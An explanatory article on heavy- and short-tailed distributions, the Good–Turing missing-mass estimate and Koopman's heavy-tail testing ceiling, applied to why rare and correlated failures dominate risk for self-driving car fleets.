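# Short-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions in machine learning, and why rare cases matter for safety

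## What short-tailed and heavy-tailed mean

The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its extreme values or rare cases. In a short-tailed distribution, the tail shrinks so fast that it adds little to the total, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks slowly enough for rare cases to add up. Human height is short-tailed, so if the tallest person in the world moved to a small town, the town's average height would hardly change. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so a billionaire moving there would greatly raise the town's average wealth.

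The difference matters in machine learning because models learn from examples, and rare events provide few of them. A self-driving car trained on millions of miles of ordinary traffic may have encountered a flooded junction once or never. The shape of the tail determines whether that gap is a small flaw or the main source of danger. Much of the dispute among engineers about the remedy also depends on the tail's shape. The remedy might be more data and larger models, a deliberate search for rare cases, or machines that stay safe in unexpected situations.

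### The exponential as the dividing line

The tail function of an uncertain quantity X, such as the cost of the next storm, is P(X > x), the probability that X exceeds x. This probability falls towards zero as x rises, and it falls more slowly for heavy tails than for light ones. Calling a distribution heavy-tailed therefore requires a standard of comparison. Nair, Wierman and Zwart point out in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that a normal distribution (the bell curve) has a heavier tail than a uniform one. An exponential distribution has a heavier tail than a normal one, but statisticians call none of the three heavy-tailed. The usual standard is the exponential distribution, whose tail function is e^(−λx), so each one-unit increase in x multiplies the probability by the same factor.

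The standard test multiplies the tail function P(X > x) by a growing exponential, e^(sx). X is heavy-tailed if the product grows without limit for every s > 0, however small. For the exponential distribution, the product is e^((s−λ)x), which grows when s is larger than λ and shrinks to zero when s is smaller. The exponential therefore narrowly fails the test and marks the border as the heaviest of the light tails. The normal fails by a wide margin because its tail falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), which is faster than any e^(sx) grows.

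The best-known distribution that passes this test is the Pareto. Its tail function is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and the exponent α, or tail index, sets how heavy the tail is. Multiplying this by e^(sx) gives a product that grows without limit for any positive s, because an exponential eventually grows faster than any power of x. This happens even when s is only 0.01. With m = 1 and α = 2, the product is about 0.0003 at x = 100 and 0.02 at x = 1,000, but it is over 100 by x = 2,000 and over a million by x = 3,000.

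A normal quantity lands more than 3 standard deviations above its mean about once in 740 draws, and more than 6 above it about once in a billion, so doubling the distance cuts the probability by a factor of about 1.4 million. With the Pareto distribution of exponent 2, one draw in 9 exceeds 3 and one in 36 exceeds 6, so doubling the threshold cuts the probability by a factor of only 4. Doubling any other threshold, such as from 1,000 to 2,000, has the same effect. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls this property scale invariance and notes that only Pareto distributions have it exactly.

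### When averages mislead

The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its tail function. For a Pareto distribution, that area is finite only if α is above 1, because otherwise x^(−α) falls too slowly. The variance is finite only if α is above 2. A Pareto distribution with α = 2 therefore has a finite mean, equal to twice its minimum value, but an infinite variance.

When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean for a sample average to approach. QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, a lecture from an open teaching project in economics, shows the same problem with the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. The running average of a thousand Cauchy draws keeps jumping and shows no sign of settling. More data do not help, because the average of any number of Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

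When the exponent is between 1 and 2, the sample average does converge to the mean, but slowly, and it is usually too low before it does. Much of the mean comes from rare, very large draws, and most samples contain too few of them. The problem remains even when the variance is finite. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how many draws it takes for an average to be as steady as the average of 30 normal draws. It takes 543 for a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, which has finite variance. For the Pareto distribution that matches the 80/20 rule, with an exponent near 1.14, it takes more than a billion extra draws.

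Wierman explains how unusually large totals arise with a classroom poll in which fifty students report their heights and Instagram follower counts. An unusually large total height probably means that many students are somewhat tall, while a total of a million followers probably means that one student is a celebrity. For most commonly used heavy-tailed distributions, when t is large, the probability that n independent draws sum to more than t is close to n·P(X > t), which is about the probability that at least one draw exceeds t by itself. A sample average then depends on whether the sample includes an extreme value like the celebrity's follower count.

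The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite (the k-th moment is the mean of X to the power k). Some authors define heavy tails by infinite moments, which excludes the lognormal. A lognormal quantity is e^Z, where Z is normal with standard deviation σ. Its tail falls roughly as e^(−(ln x)²/2σ²). Because (ln x)² grows more slowly than x, the tail multiplied by e^(sx) still grows without limit for any s > 0. The tail therefore falls more slowly than any exponential, but faster than any power of x. With σ = 1, doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 cuts the tail about eightfold, and doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts it about 170-fold. Taleb finds that the lognormal behaves much like a normal when σ is small and much like a power law when σ is large.

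### How large one event is, and how many rare kinds there are

The quantities discussed so far all have a size. When that size measures harm, the upper end of the distribution is the severity tail, the few events that each do very great damage. Hurricanes are a standard example. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011) studied losses from natural disasters, among other data, in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*. According to the accompanying summary, Hurricane Andrew held the American cost record at $41.5 billion until Katrina set a new one at $91 billion, both in 2011 dollars. The new record was more than twice the old one, a jump nobody expects in the record for human height.

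People who work on machine learning often mean something else by the tail. They divide situations into kinds, a few common and many rare, and the rare kinds together make up the frequency tail. A kangaroo on the road is not larger or smaller than a broken traffic light, so P(X > x) can't be applied until the kinds are ranked from most common to rarest. If X is the rank of a case's kind, the tail P(X > x) is the share of all cases that fall outside the x most common kinds.

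In a geometric distribution, which has a short tail, the kinds of cases can be ranked from most to least common so that each is a fixed fraction as common as the one before it. In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common kind has probability proportional to i^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, use the Zipf form to reason about driving data at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They call β = 2 a moderate tail, like that of natural language, and β = 1.25 a heavier one.

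| List | Share of the commonest kind | Share outside the 100 commonest | Share outside the 10,000 commonest | Kinds needed to cover 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, ratio 0.9 | 10% | 0.003% | practically nil | 44 |
| Zipf, β = 2 | 61% | 0.6% | 0.006% | 61 |
| Zipf, β = 1.25 | 22% | 27% | 8.7% | about 57 million |

In the bottom row, each kind beyond the hundredth accounts for less than 0.07% of cases, but together these kinds account for more than a quarter. The share left uncovered by the i most common kinds falls as i^(1−β), so with β = 1.25, covering a hundred times as many kinds shrinks that share only by a factor of about three. How much the rare kinds add up to depends more on the exponent than on whether the distribution counts as heavy-tailed. Both Zipf lists are heavy-tailed in the formal sense, but with β = 2 a hundred kinds cover nearly all cases.

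Another way to compare lists is to count the kinds that have at least a given probability, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) does. On the geometric list, about 110 kinds have a probability of at least one in a million, and 175 have a probability of at least one in a billion. On the Zipf list with β = 1.25, the same change in threshold raises the count from roughly 19,000 to 4.7 million. The geometric list is the natural counterpart of the exponential distribution, since lowering the threshold adds few rare kinds.

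None of this shows which row of the table describes real roads. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose their values of β to illustrate a formula and did not measure them from traffic. Koopman (2018) was sensibly cautious and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in slides that compared a hundred kinds of surprise on the road with a hundred thousand rarer ones. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail makes a straight line and an exponential tail bends downwards, and researchers in many fields have claimed heavy tails because their plots looked roughly straight. Nair and colleagues describe how more careful statistics later overturned some of those claims, including ones about the internet's wiring and the power grid.

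The events in the frequency tail are not always the ones in the severity tail. Someone in a chicken costume on the pavement is a rare sight, but a car that misreads the costume may do no harm. A rear-end collision at motorway speed is a familiar kind of event that can kill several people. Writers easily switch between the two senses, and *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman's essay on self-driving cars, uses both within a few paragraphs. It first discusses severity, comparing severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which even a record of a million tickets would probably not include. It then turns to frequency, describing the heavy tail as a huge number of individually unlikely events whose combined risk is too large to ignore. Safety engineers have reason to worry about both, but the remedies differ. More examples of more kinds of events will shrink the frequency tail, while for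 the severity tail it may help more to limit the damage that any one event can do.

### Seven words for tails, and harm with a ceiling

Nair and colleagues warn that five people from different fields are likely to give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed". "Light" and "thin" are the usual opposites of "heavy", and "short" generally means the same as they do. Many authors reserve "fat" for tails that fall as a power of x, which includes the Pareto distribution but not the lognormal. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses "thick" for anything with more weight in the extremes than a normal distribution, uses "fat" for the most extreme thick tails, and avoids "heavy" and "long" as ambiguous. In probability theory, "long-tailed" means that once a quantity has passed a very high level, it is almost certain to pass a slightly higher one too. Engineers who speak of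 the long tail of driving usually mean the frequency tail instead.

"Short-tailed" also has a stricter use, for quantities that cannot exceed a fixed limit. This use fits a classification from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest value in a sample. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains that the behaviour of the maximum depends on a number ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy like a Pareto tail, with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail counts as light. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper limit, so it is short-tailed in the strict sense. These labels do not always agree with the exponential test, since the lognormal has ξ = 0 but is heavy-tailed by that test.

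Most harms have an upper limit. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Any quantity with an upper limit has finite moments and is light-tailed by the exponential test. Applied literally, the test would classify most disasters as short-tailed, which would not help people plan for them.

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) presents a way to estimate the mean of a quantity with a finite but very high ceiling. The data will all lie far below the ceiling, and over that range the tail may be indistinguishable from a Pareto tail, even one with an infinite mean. Taleb and Cirillo transform the data so that the ceiling moves to infinity while values well below it barely change, fit a heavy tail to the transformed data, and convert the result back. The resulting estimate of the true mean is finite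 but often well above the average of the observed data.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 0.5, except that every loss above a million is replaced by a million. The median loss is 4. The mean is about 2,000, and 95% of it comes from the 1% of losses above 10,000. More than a third of samples of 100 losses contain none of those, and their averages are around 100, about a twentieth of the true mean. If the cap were a hundred times higher, the mean would be about ten times higher, but about 90% of samples of 100 would be unchanged. When harm has a limit, "heavy" can therefore sensibly mean that the tail follows a power law over most of the range that matters, and that events near the limit dominate the mean. The limit on total harm can also be higher than it appears. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a reinsurer whose contracts each cap the claim. If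 many of the contracts cover the same source of risk, the caps add up.

### Training data, expected loss and the test set

Engineers build a model by adjusting it to fit examples called the training data. For a driving model, these might be camera images, each paired with what a human driver did next. A loss function scores each output, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's expected loss is its average score over the distribution the examples come from. If examples of kind i have probability p_i and average loss ℓ_i, the expected loss is the sum of p_i·ℓ_i over all kinds. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training data instead. Engineers then estimate the expected loss using a test set of examples from the same source that they kept out of training.

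Because the expected loss weights each kind of case by its probability p_i, complete failure on a kind that occurs once in a million cases adds only one millionth to the loss. A test set of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing no instance of that kind. Rare kinds affect the score substantially only when their combined probability is large. If a model handles the 100 most common kinds perfectly and gets everything else wrong, its error rate is 0.003% on the geometric list and 27% on the Zipf list with β = 1.25.

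A test set of ordinary size would measure that 27% to within about a percentage point. Each score is 0 or 1, so no single case can move the average much, however many rare kinds there are. This scoring ignores how much harm each error does. It gives the same expected loss to a car that brakes for a plastic bag once in a thousand cases and a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian once in a thousand cases. Weighting each error by its harm would separate them. But if the harms are heavy-tailed, the weighted average has all the problems of heavy-tailed averages, and a test set will usually make the system look safer than it is.

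### Rare cases and distribution shift

Training data can lack a case because the case rarely happens, or because the data came from somewhere it could not happen. Koopman's essay illustrates the difference with a plot of training examples, which form one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. Point A lies between the clusters and might be a road still damp after rain. With no examples like it, the system may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far outside both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, for which the system has no basis for a response. Engineers usually call both points out-of-distribution. Koopman adds a trickier possibility, an isolated point that belongs to the distribution the data should represent. For instance, oil or sand can make a dry road slippery, but so rarely that the training data contains no example.

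The oil slick is rare within the distribution. If it has probability p, finding the first example takes about 1/p cases on average, so enough data from the same source will eventually include one. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people gathered the data and those in which they use the model. If the cars recorded only on sunny days, more data from sunny days will not include rain. Points A and B could each be a rare case or a result of shift. For example, a frozen road is a rare case if the fleet drove all year in a mild climate, but a shift if the fleet did not drive in winter.

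Rare cases and shifted cases call for different checks. A test set from the same source as the training data contains rare cases in roughly their true proportion, so a large enough one will reveal failures on them. It contains no shifted cases at any size, so a model trained on data without rain can score very well on a test set that also has none. Statisticians can use a sample to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of kinds of cases that have not yet appeared, but the estimate applies only to the source that produced the sample.

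How odd a scene looks to a person is a poor guide to how rare it is in the training data, whether the distribution is short-tailed or heavy-tailed. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, which can include ice cream vans in winter and heavy coats in summer. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. But Koopman goes too far in adding that, equipment faults aside, every mistake by an automated vehicle is an edge case by definition. A model can also get well-represented cases wrong because of bad labels or a lack of capacity, and if every mistake counts as an edge case, we can't investigate whether under-representation caused it.

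Familiar things can also combine into something new. A pedestrian holding the pole of a fixed stop sign will soon cross, and the car may then go. A road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole wants the car to wait until the sign turns. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not include these combinations, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose road scenes vary in 20 independent features, each present in one scene in ten. The 211 most common combinations are those with at most two features present. Nearly a third of all scenes fall outside them, spread over about a million combinations, each of which occurs in fewer than one in 5,000 scenes.

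## How rare events come to dominate risk in driving

A rare situation endangers people only if the car is likely to mishandle it and the mistake can hurt someone. The risk from situations of kind i is therefore f_i·q_i·h_i, where f_i is the share of miles on which they occur, q_i is the chance of a failure per such mile, and h_i is the average harm per failure. The total risk, or expected harm per mile, is the sum of these products over all kinds. This is the expected loss with each error weighted by its harm. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) applies a similar measure to software that adapts itself, combining the severity of a failure with the software's reliability in each class of situation.

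The figures in this table are invented. A harm of 1 stands for a dented bumper.

| Kind of situation | Miles, out of 100 million | Failures per million miles | Harm per failure | Total harm | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 98.9 million | 1 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| Roadworks | 1 million | 50 | 4 | 200 | 15% |
| 1,000 rare kinds together | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 77% |

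The thousand rare kinds of situation make up a thousandth of the miles driven but cause more than three-quarters of the harm. Each kind adds less than 0.1% of the total harm, so an engineer who ignored every kind that seemed negligible by itself would ignore all of them.

Rare situations dominate the risk only if the failure rate rises steeply as situations get rarer. If the car failed no more often per mile in rare situations than in ordinary traffic, those situations would cause only 0.3% of the harm. There is reason to expect some rise, because a model has few examples of rare situations to learn from, but *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) cautions that not every rare case is difficult, even when the developers never saw it. Engineers have to find out how much rare cases add to the remaining risk.

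American traffic provides a real example of the same arithmetic. According to *Quick Facts 2024* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), motorcycles covered 0.7% of vehicle miles in 2024, and motorcyclists accounted for 16% of traffic deaths. Motorcycles are an ordinary part of traffic, so the example shows only that a vehicle type's share of miles can be a very poor guide to its share of harm.

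Safety standards for cars define risk in much the same way, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but not all of them require engineers to total it across hazards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the usual practice in the car industry, in which engineers list the hazards, analyse each one, and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, a general standard for road vehicles, does not explicitly require a total, but UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends one. Leaving out the total matters little when the list of hazards is short.

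### How often people crash

Automated cars are usually compared with human drivers. In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads over 3.3 trillion vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). That is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 84 million. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo, uses an earlier estimate of 39,345 deaths, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. NHTSA projects that the rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

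Less serious events are far more common. In 2024 crashes injured about 74 people per 100 million miles, about 60 times the death rate. The first row of the table below comes from the US National Safety Council, which also estimates the crashes nobody reports to the police. The other rows use NHTSA's counts.

| Event, United States, 2024 | Number | Vehicle miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including unreported ones | 13.1 million | 250,000 |
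| Police-reported crash with property damage only | 4.5 million | 740,000 |
| Crash with injuries but no deaths | 1.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 91 million |

The average American licence holder drives about 13,700 miles a year. At these rates, that person would be in a police-reported crash about once every 22 years and in a fatal one about once every 4,300 years. A million miles of ordinary human driving would include about two police-reported crashes but would have only about a 1% chance of including a fatal one. A million miles without a crash is therefore some evidence about the overall crash rate but almost none about the rate of fatal crashes. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) makes the same point about deciding when to release an automated vehicle. The rarest events often matter most to that decision, and they leave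 it uncertain even after millions of test miles.

Fatal crashes are rare, but many have familiar causes. According to NHTSA, 30% of traffic deaths in 2024 were in crashes involving a drunk driver and 29% were in crashes involving a speeding driver, with some overlap. A self-driving car can't be drunk, so one that also doesn't speed should avoid many of these crashes. The crashes it still has will have a different mix of causes, and unfamiliar situations may account for a larger share of them than they do for human drivers.

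### Koopman's two worlds

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) worked out what happens when engineers try to remove such situations by driving the car and fixing each failure as it occurs. The cars in Koopman's two examples are equally safe at the start, with one dangerous surprise per million miles. In the first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and the car meets each one once per 100 billion miles on average.

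The engineers then test for a billion miles and fix every fault they see. With 100 kinds, each kind appears about ten times on average. The probability that a given kind never appears is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will almost certainly find and fix all of them. With 100,000 kinds, each kind has only about a 1% chance of appearing. The engineers find and fix about 995 of them, leaving about 99,005. The car then meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles on average, compared with every million miles before testing.

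If each kind of surprise turns up an average of once per T miles, then after m miles of testing, a fraction e^(−m/T) of the kinds will on average still be unseen. The table uses this formula to give expected values for both examples.

| Test miles | Miles per surprise, 100 kinds | Miles per surprise, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
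| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | practically none left | 1.1 million |
| 100 billion | practically none left | 2.7 million |

Koopman calls this limit on progress the heavy-tail testing ceiling. The limit is practical rather than absolute. In the example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, cutting their overall rate tenfold takes about 230 billion miles of driving. No test programme could cover that distance, but all the traffic in the United States does so in under four weeks.

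The example also shows how judging hazards one at a time can mislead engineers. Suppose every surprise killed one person. With 100,000 kinds, each kind would cause 0.001 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a thousandth of the human rate, and engineers might well accept it. Together they would cause 100 deaths per 100 million miles, 84 times the human rate. If only one surprise in a hundred were fatal, the total would be close to the human rate, and a billion miles of testing and fixing would reduce that total by 1%.

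### When the assumptions fail

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that every fix works, that each fix cures exactly one kind, and that the kinds turn up independently.

Suppose instead that each attempted fix works half the time. With 100 kinds of surprise this matters little, because a fault that survives one repair soon turns up again and the engineers get another try. After a billion miles the car would still go about 150 million miles between surprises. With 100,000 kinds, the engineers rarely get a second try, so the already tiny gain halves. Koopman warned in the later essay on edge cases that retraining a car on a situation it mishandled may not fix the problem, and speculated that systems trained as a single network from camera to steering are especially hard to correct.

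A fix can also introduce a new fault. In the 100,000-kind example, each good fix removes a fault that appears once per 100 billion miles. One bad fix that introduces a fault appearing once per 100 million miles would undo a thousand good fixes, more than the whole billion-mile test produces. Rerunning the old tests gives limited protection against such faults. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which debugging a program until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find.

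The most important assumption is that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix removed 100 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 1,000 families, each turning up once per billion miles. A billion miles of testing would then remove 63% of the surprises instead of 1%. If each fix removed 1,000 kinds, the long list would behave exactly like the list of 100, and the ceiling would disappear. Whether iterative improvement can handle a long tail therefore depends on how far each lesson carries over to situations the car has not met, so the forum essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes too far in arguing that it cannot. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the 2018 post in which Koopman introduced the idea, claims that a heavy tail *could* defeat a simple drive, fail and fix process, and that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations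 will help.

Surprises also come in clusters. A storm can bring floods, fallen branches and dead traffic lights on the same afternoon. If each kind of surprise is still as frequent in the long run, clustering affects the reliability of the average result more than the average itself. A test programme that happened to miss the worst storms would miss most of the surprises that storms cause, and its engineers could not tell this from the test record.

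The example also simplifies by treating all kinds of surprise as equally frequent. Suppose half of the initial surprises come from 50 kinds that each appear once per 100 million miles, and half from 50,000 kinds that each appear once per 100 billion miles. The first billion test miles would double the distance between surprises, to about 2.02 million miles. The second billion would raise it only to 2.04 million. After the first billion miles, a company could easily mistake the doubling for a trend.

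Finally, new kinds of rare event can appear while engineers are dealing with the old ones. With 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing lets engineers eliminate about a thousand. If new types of vehicle, road layout or street custom added a thousand equally rare kinds in the same period, the car would be no safer at the end.

We still don't know which example real roads resemble. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* calls the distribution of driving conditions long-tailed and "potentially even heavy-tailed". Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448, a standard covering cars whose design proves inadequate even when nothing breaks, depends on developers being able to find enough of the hazards before release. They say this might be impossible if the hazards are heavy-tailed. Their objection doesn't require knowing the exact shape of the tail, because a long list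 of very rare hazards is plausible and a test of ordinary length would encounter few of them.

### Why a growing fleet meets more surprises

A fleet that drives ten times as many miles encounters ten times as many surprises, even if each car is just as safe. Suppose each car drives 1,000 miles a week and encounters one dangerous surprise per million miles. A fleet of 100 cars encounters one about every ten weeks. A fleet of 4,000, roughly the number of cars Waymo recalled in June 2026, encounters four a week, and a fleet of 100,000 encounters 100 a week.

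How long the fleet keeps meeting new kinds of surprise depends on the tail. With Koopman's 100 kinds, the fleet of 100,000 cars would see about 63 in its first week and nearly all of them within five weeks. With 100,000 kinds, the same fleet would meet about a hundred new kinds in the first week, and after a year of successful repairs it would still meet about 95 a week. On a mailing list, the safety engineer Squair (2018) concluded from Koopman's argument that very rare events become visible when a company goes into production and multiplies its fleet.

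Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects a new set of quirks to become problems with every tenfold increase in fleet size. With 10 cars, a company can do well by driving down the road without hitting things. With 100, it starts to deal with wet concrete, towed vehicles and poles in the middle of the street. A million cars will routinely meet one-in-a-million situations. These thresholds are an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, not measurements, but a fleet that drives more will encounter rare situations more often.

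The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep running into situations they are not prepared for. A growing fleet would produce more such stories even if the rate of these events per mile stayed constant, so the stories alone do not show whether the rate has changed. Expanding into new cities adds miles, but it could also raise the rate, because it takes the cars onto roads unlike those in their training data (a distribution shift).

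Fleet growth also speeds up learning, because each surprise is a chance to fix something. A fleet of 100,000 cars would drive 5.2 billion miles a year and need about 44 years to cover the 230 billion miles that cut the rate tenfold in the 100,000-kind example. A million cars would need less than five years. By then, either fleet would have met about 90,000 dangerous surprises on public roads, one for each kind it had fixed. That number would fall only if fixes carried over to other kinds, or if there were some way to find the kinds before cars met them there.

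### When thousands of cars share a fault

The harm from an ordinary crash is fairly limited, because a car holds few people and hits few others. The 36,297 fatal crashes in the United States in 2024 killed an average of 1.08 people each. Human drivers also make mistakes largely independently of one another, so the national death toll changes slowly. From 2014 to 2025, it stayed between about 33,000 and 43,000 a year, despite the COVID-19 pandemic.

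Cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same time. On December 11, 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the mismatch between the angles of the two trucks led the software to predict the pickup's path wrongly. Nobody was hurt. If a human driver had misjudged the pickup, the next driver might well have judged it correctly, but the second Waymo had the same flaw as the first. Shared software also makes repairs easier, and Waymo fixed the fault across its whole fleet with one update.

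Extreme days can become much more likely when cars share a fault. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, about one stalls each day, and more than ten stall on about one day in 100 million. Now suppose the only cause is a shared fault that stalls every car on one day in 10,000. The average is still one stall a day, and the risk sum is the same if each stall does the same harm. But the city now typically goes decades without a stall, then has 10,000 blocked lanes in one day. That day could well do more than 10,000 times the harm of one stall, because an ambulance can get round one stopped car but perhaps not thousands.

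Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) says that passengers were stuck for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars, though the police reported no injuries.

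The common cause of failure can also lie outside the software. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and snarled traffic across San Francisco when a power cut hit the city in December 2025. Koopman and Widen describe an earlier case in which robotaxis were stranded after a nearby concert overloaded the mobile phone network. In such cases, one rare event exposes the same weakness in every car it affects. It may also overwhelm the remote staff who assist the cars because, as Koopman points out, a power cut can make many cars request help at once.

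Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single car, which is partly why engineers can overlook the danger of many cars stopping together. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work by August 2023. Koopman and Widen say no such case had definitively been shown to harm anyone, but they count the delays as a risk. Their proposed definition of risk covers patterns of losses and losses with a common cause, as well as single events.

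Shared faults have so far caused dents and blocked streets, and the evidence that one could kill many people is indirect. The fault that made cars stop in Wuhan could in principle have made them fail to brake, and the number of cars exposed to such a fault grows with the fleet. Even if each crash can kill only a few people, the total can be high when one fault causes many crashes, as with the reinsurer whose capped contracts all covered the same source of risk.

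## Why a model trained on typical data learns rare cases slowly

Rare situations account for most of the risk in driving only if a car fails much more often in them than in ordinary traffic. The usual way of training a model makes this higher failure rate likely, though some explanations for why are stronger than others.

### How little a rare case counts

Stochastic gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program takes a few examples, calculates which change to the weights would most reduce the loss on those examples, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Over many steps, a kind of situation with probability p influences the weights roughly in proportion to p.

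Learning to handle a one-in-a-million situation barely lowers a model's expected loss, even if the model always fails in it. If the model also gets 1% of ordinary cases wrong, correcting one in 10,000 of those errors would lower the expected loss by the same amount.

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing oncoming traffic. A car could mishandle this scene every time and still have an excellent average time between failures. They regard such a failure as worse than a random one because it will recur whenever a similar scene comes up. Their remedy, scenario boosting, trains the model on the worst kinds of scenario it can find, not only on the average.

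A model can still learn a rare case even if its probability p is small. Once the model handles the common cases well, their loss is low, so they mostly stop changing the weights. The small updates from rare cases could then add up without being cancelled. If a model stays bad at rare cases, there must be another cause, and the simplest possible one is that the training data contain no examples of them.

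### Estimating what the data have missed

A kind of case with probability p has a (1−p)^n chance of not appearing in n independent examples. The expected missing mass, meaning the total probability of the kinds that haven't appeared, is therefore the sum of p_i(1−p_i)^n over all kinds. Nobody knows the p_i for real roads, but the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found that you can estimate the sum without them by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of examples.

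The estimate works because a kind i with probability p_i appears exactly once in n examples with probability n·p_i(1−p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p_i(1−p_i)^(n−1), the expected missing mass after n−1 examples. When n is large, this is nearly the same as the expected missing mass after n examples.

Koopman imagines two cars, one facing 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. After 100 million miles, each car has met about 100 surprises. With 100 kinds, about 37 will have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is a 37% chance that the next surprise will be a new kind. With 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise will be the only one of its kind, so the estimate is close to 100%. Engineers who kept recording each kind of surprise after fixing it could tell which situation they faced long before they had found most of the faults.

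The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen kinds, but not how many there are or how much harm they do. A missing mass of 1% could consist of ten kinds or ten million. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the cases. If they group all fallen motorcyclists together, that kind will soon have several examples, but if they separate riders by posture, clothing and light, most kinds will have only one example and the estimate will rise. Ideally, two cases would count as the same kind if learning one taught the model to handle the other, but engineers can't easily know that in advance.

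### How quickly more data helps

After n examples, a kind of example much more common than 1 in n has almost certainly appeared, and one much rarer almost certainly has not. The missing mass (the total probability of the kinds that have not appeared) is therefore roughly the total probability of all kinds rarer than 1 in n.

In the geometric list with ratio 0.9, the probabilities of all the kinds below any threshold add up to about ten times that threshold. With a threshold of 1/n, the missing mass is about 10/n, so a hundred times as much data makes it a hundred times smaller.

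In a Zipf list, the case at rank i has probability proportional to i^(−β), with β > 1. The rank at which this probability drops to 1/n grows as n^(1/β). Since the share of cases beyond rank i falls as i^(1−β), the missing mass (the total probability of cases absent from n training examples) falls as n^(−(β−1)/β). This rate is n^(−1/2) when β = 2, but only n^(−1/5) when β = 1.25.

| List | Missing mass after 1,000 examples | After 100,000 | After 10 million | Cut from 100 times the data |
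|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, ratio 0.9 | 0.95% | 0.0095% | 0.000095% | 100-fold |
| Zipf, β = 2 | 2.2% | 0.22% | 0.022% | 10-fold |
| Zipf, β = 1.25 | 27% | 11% | 4.3% | 2.5-fold |

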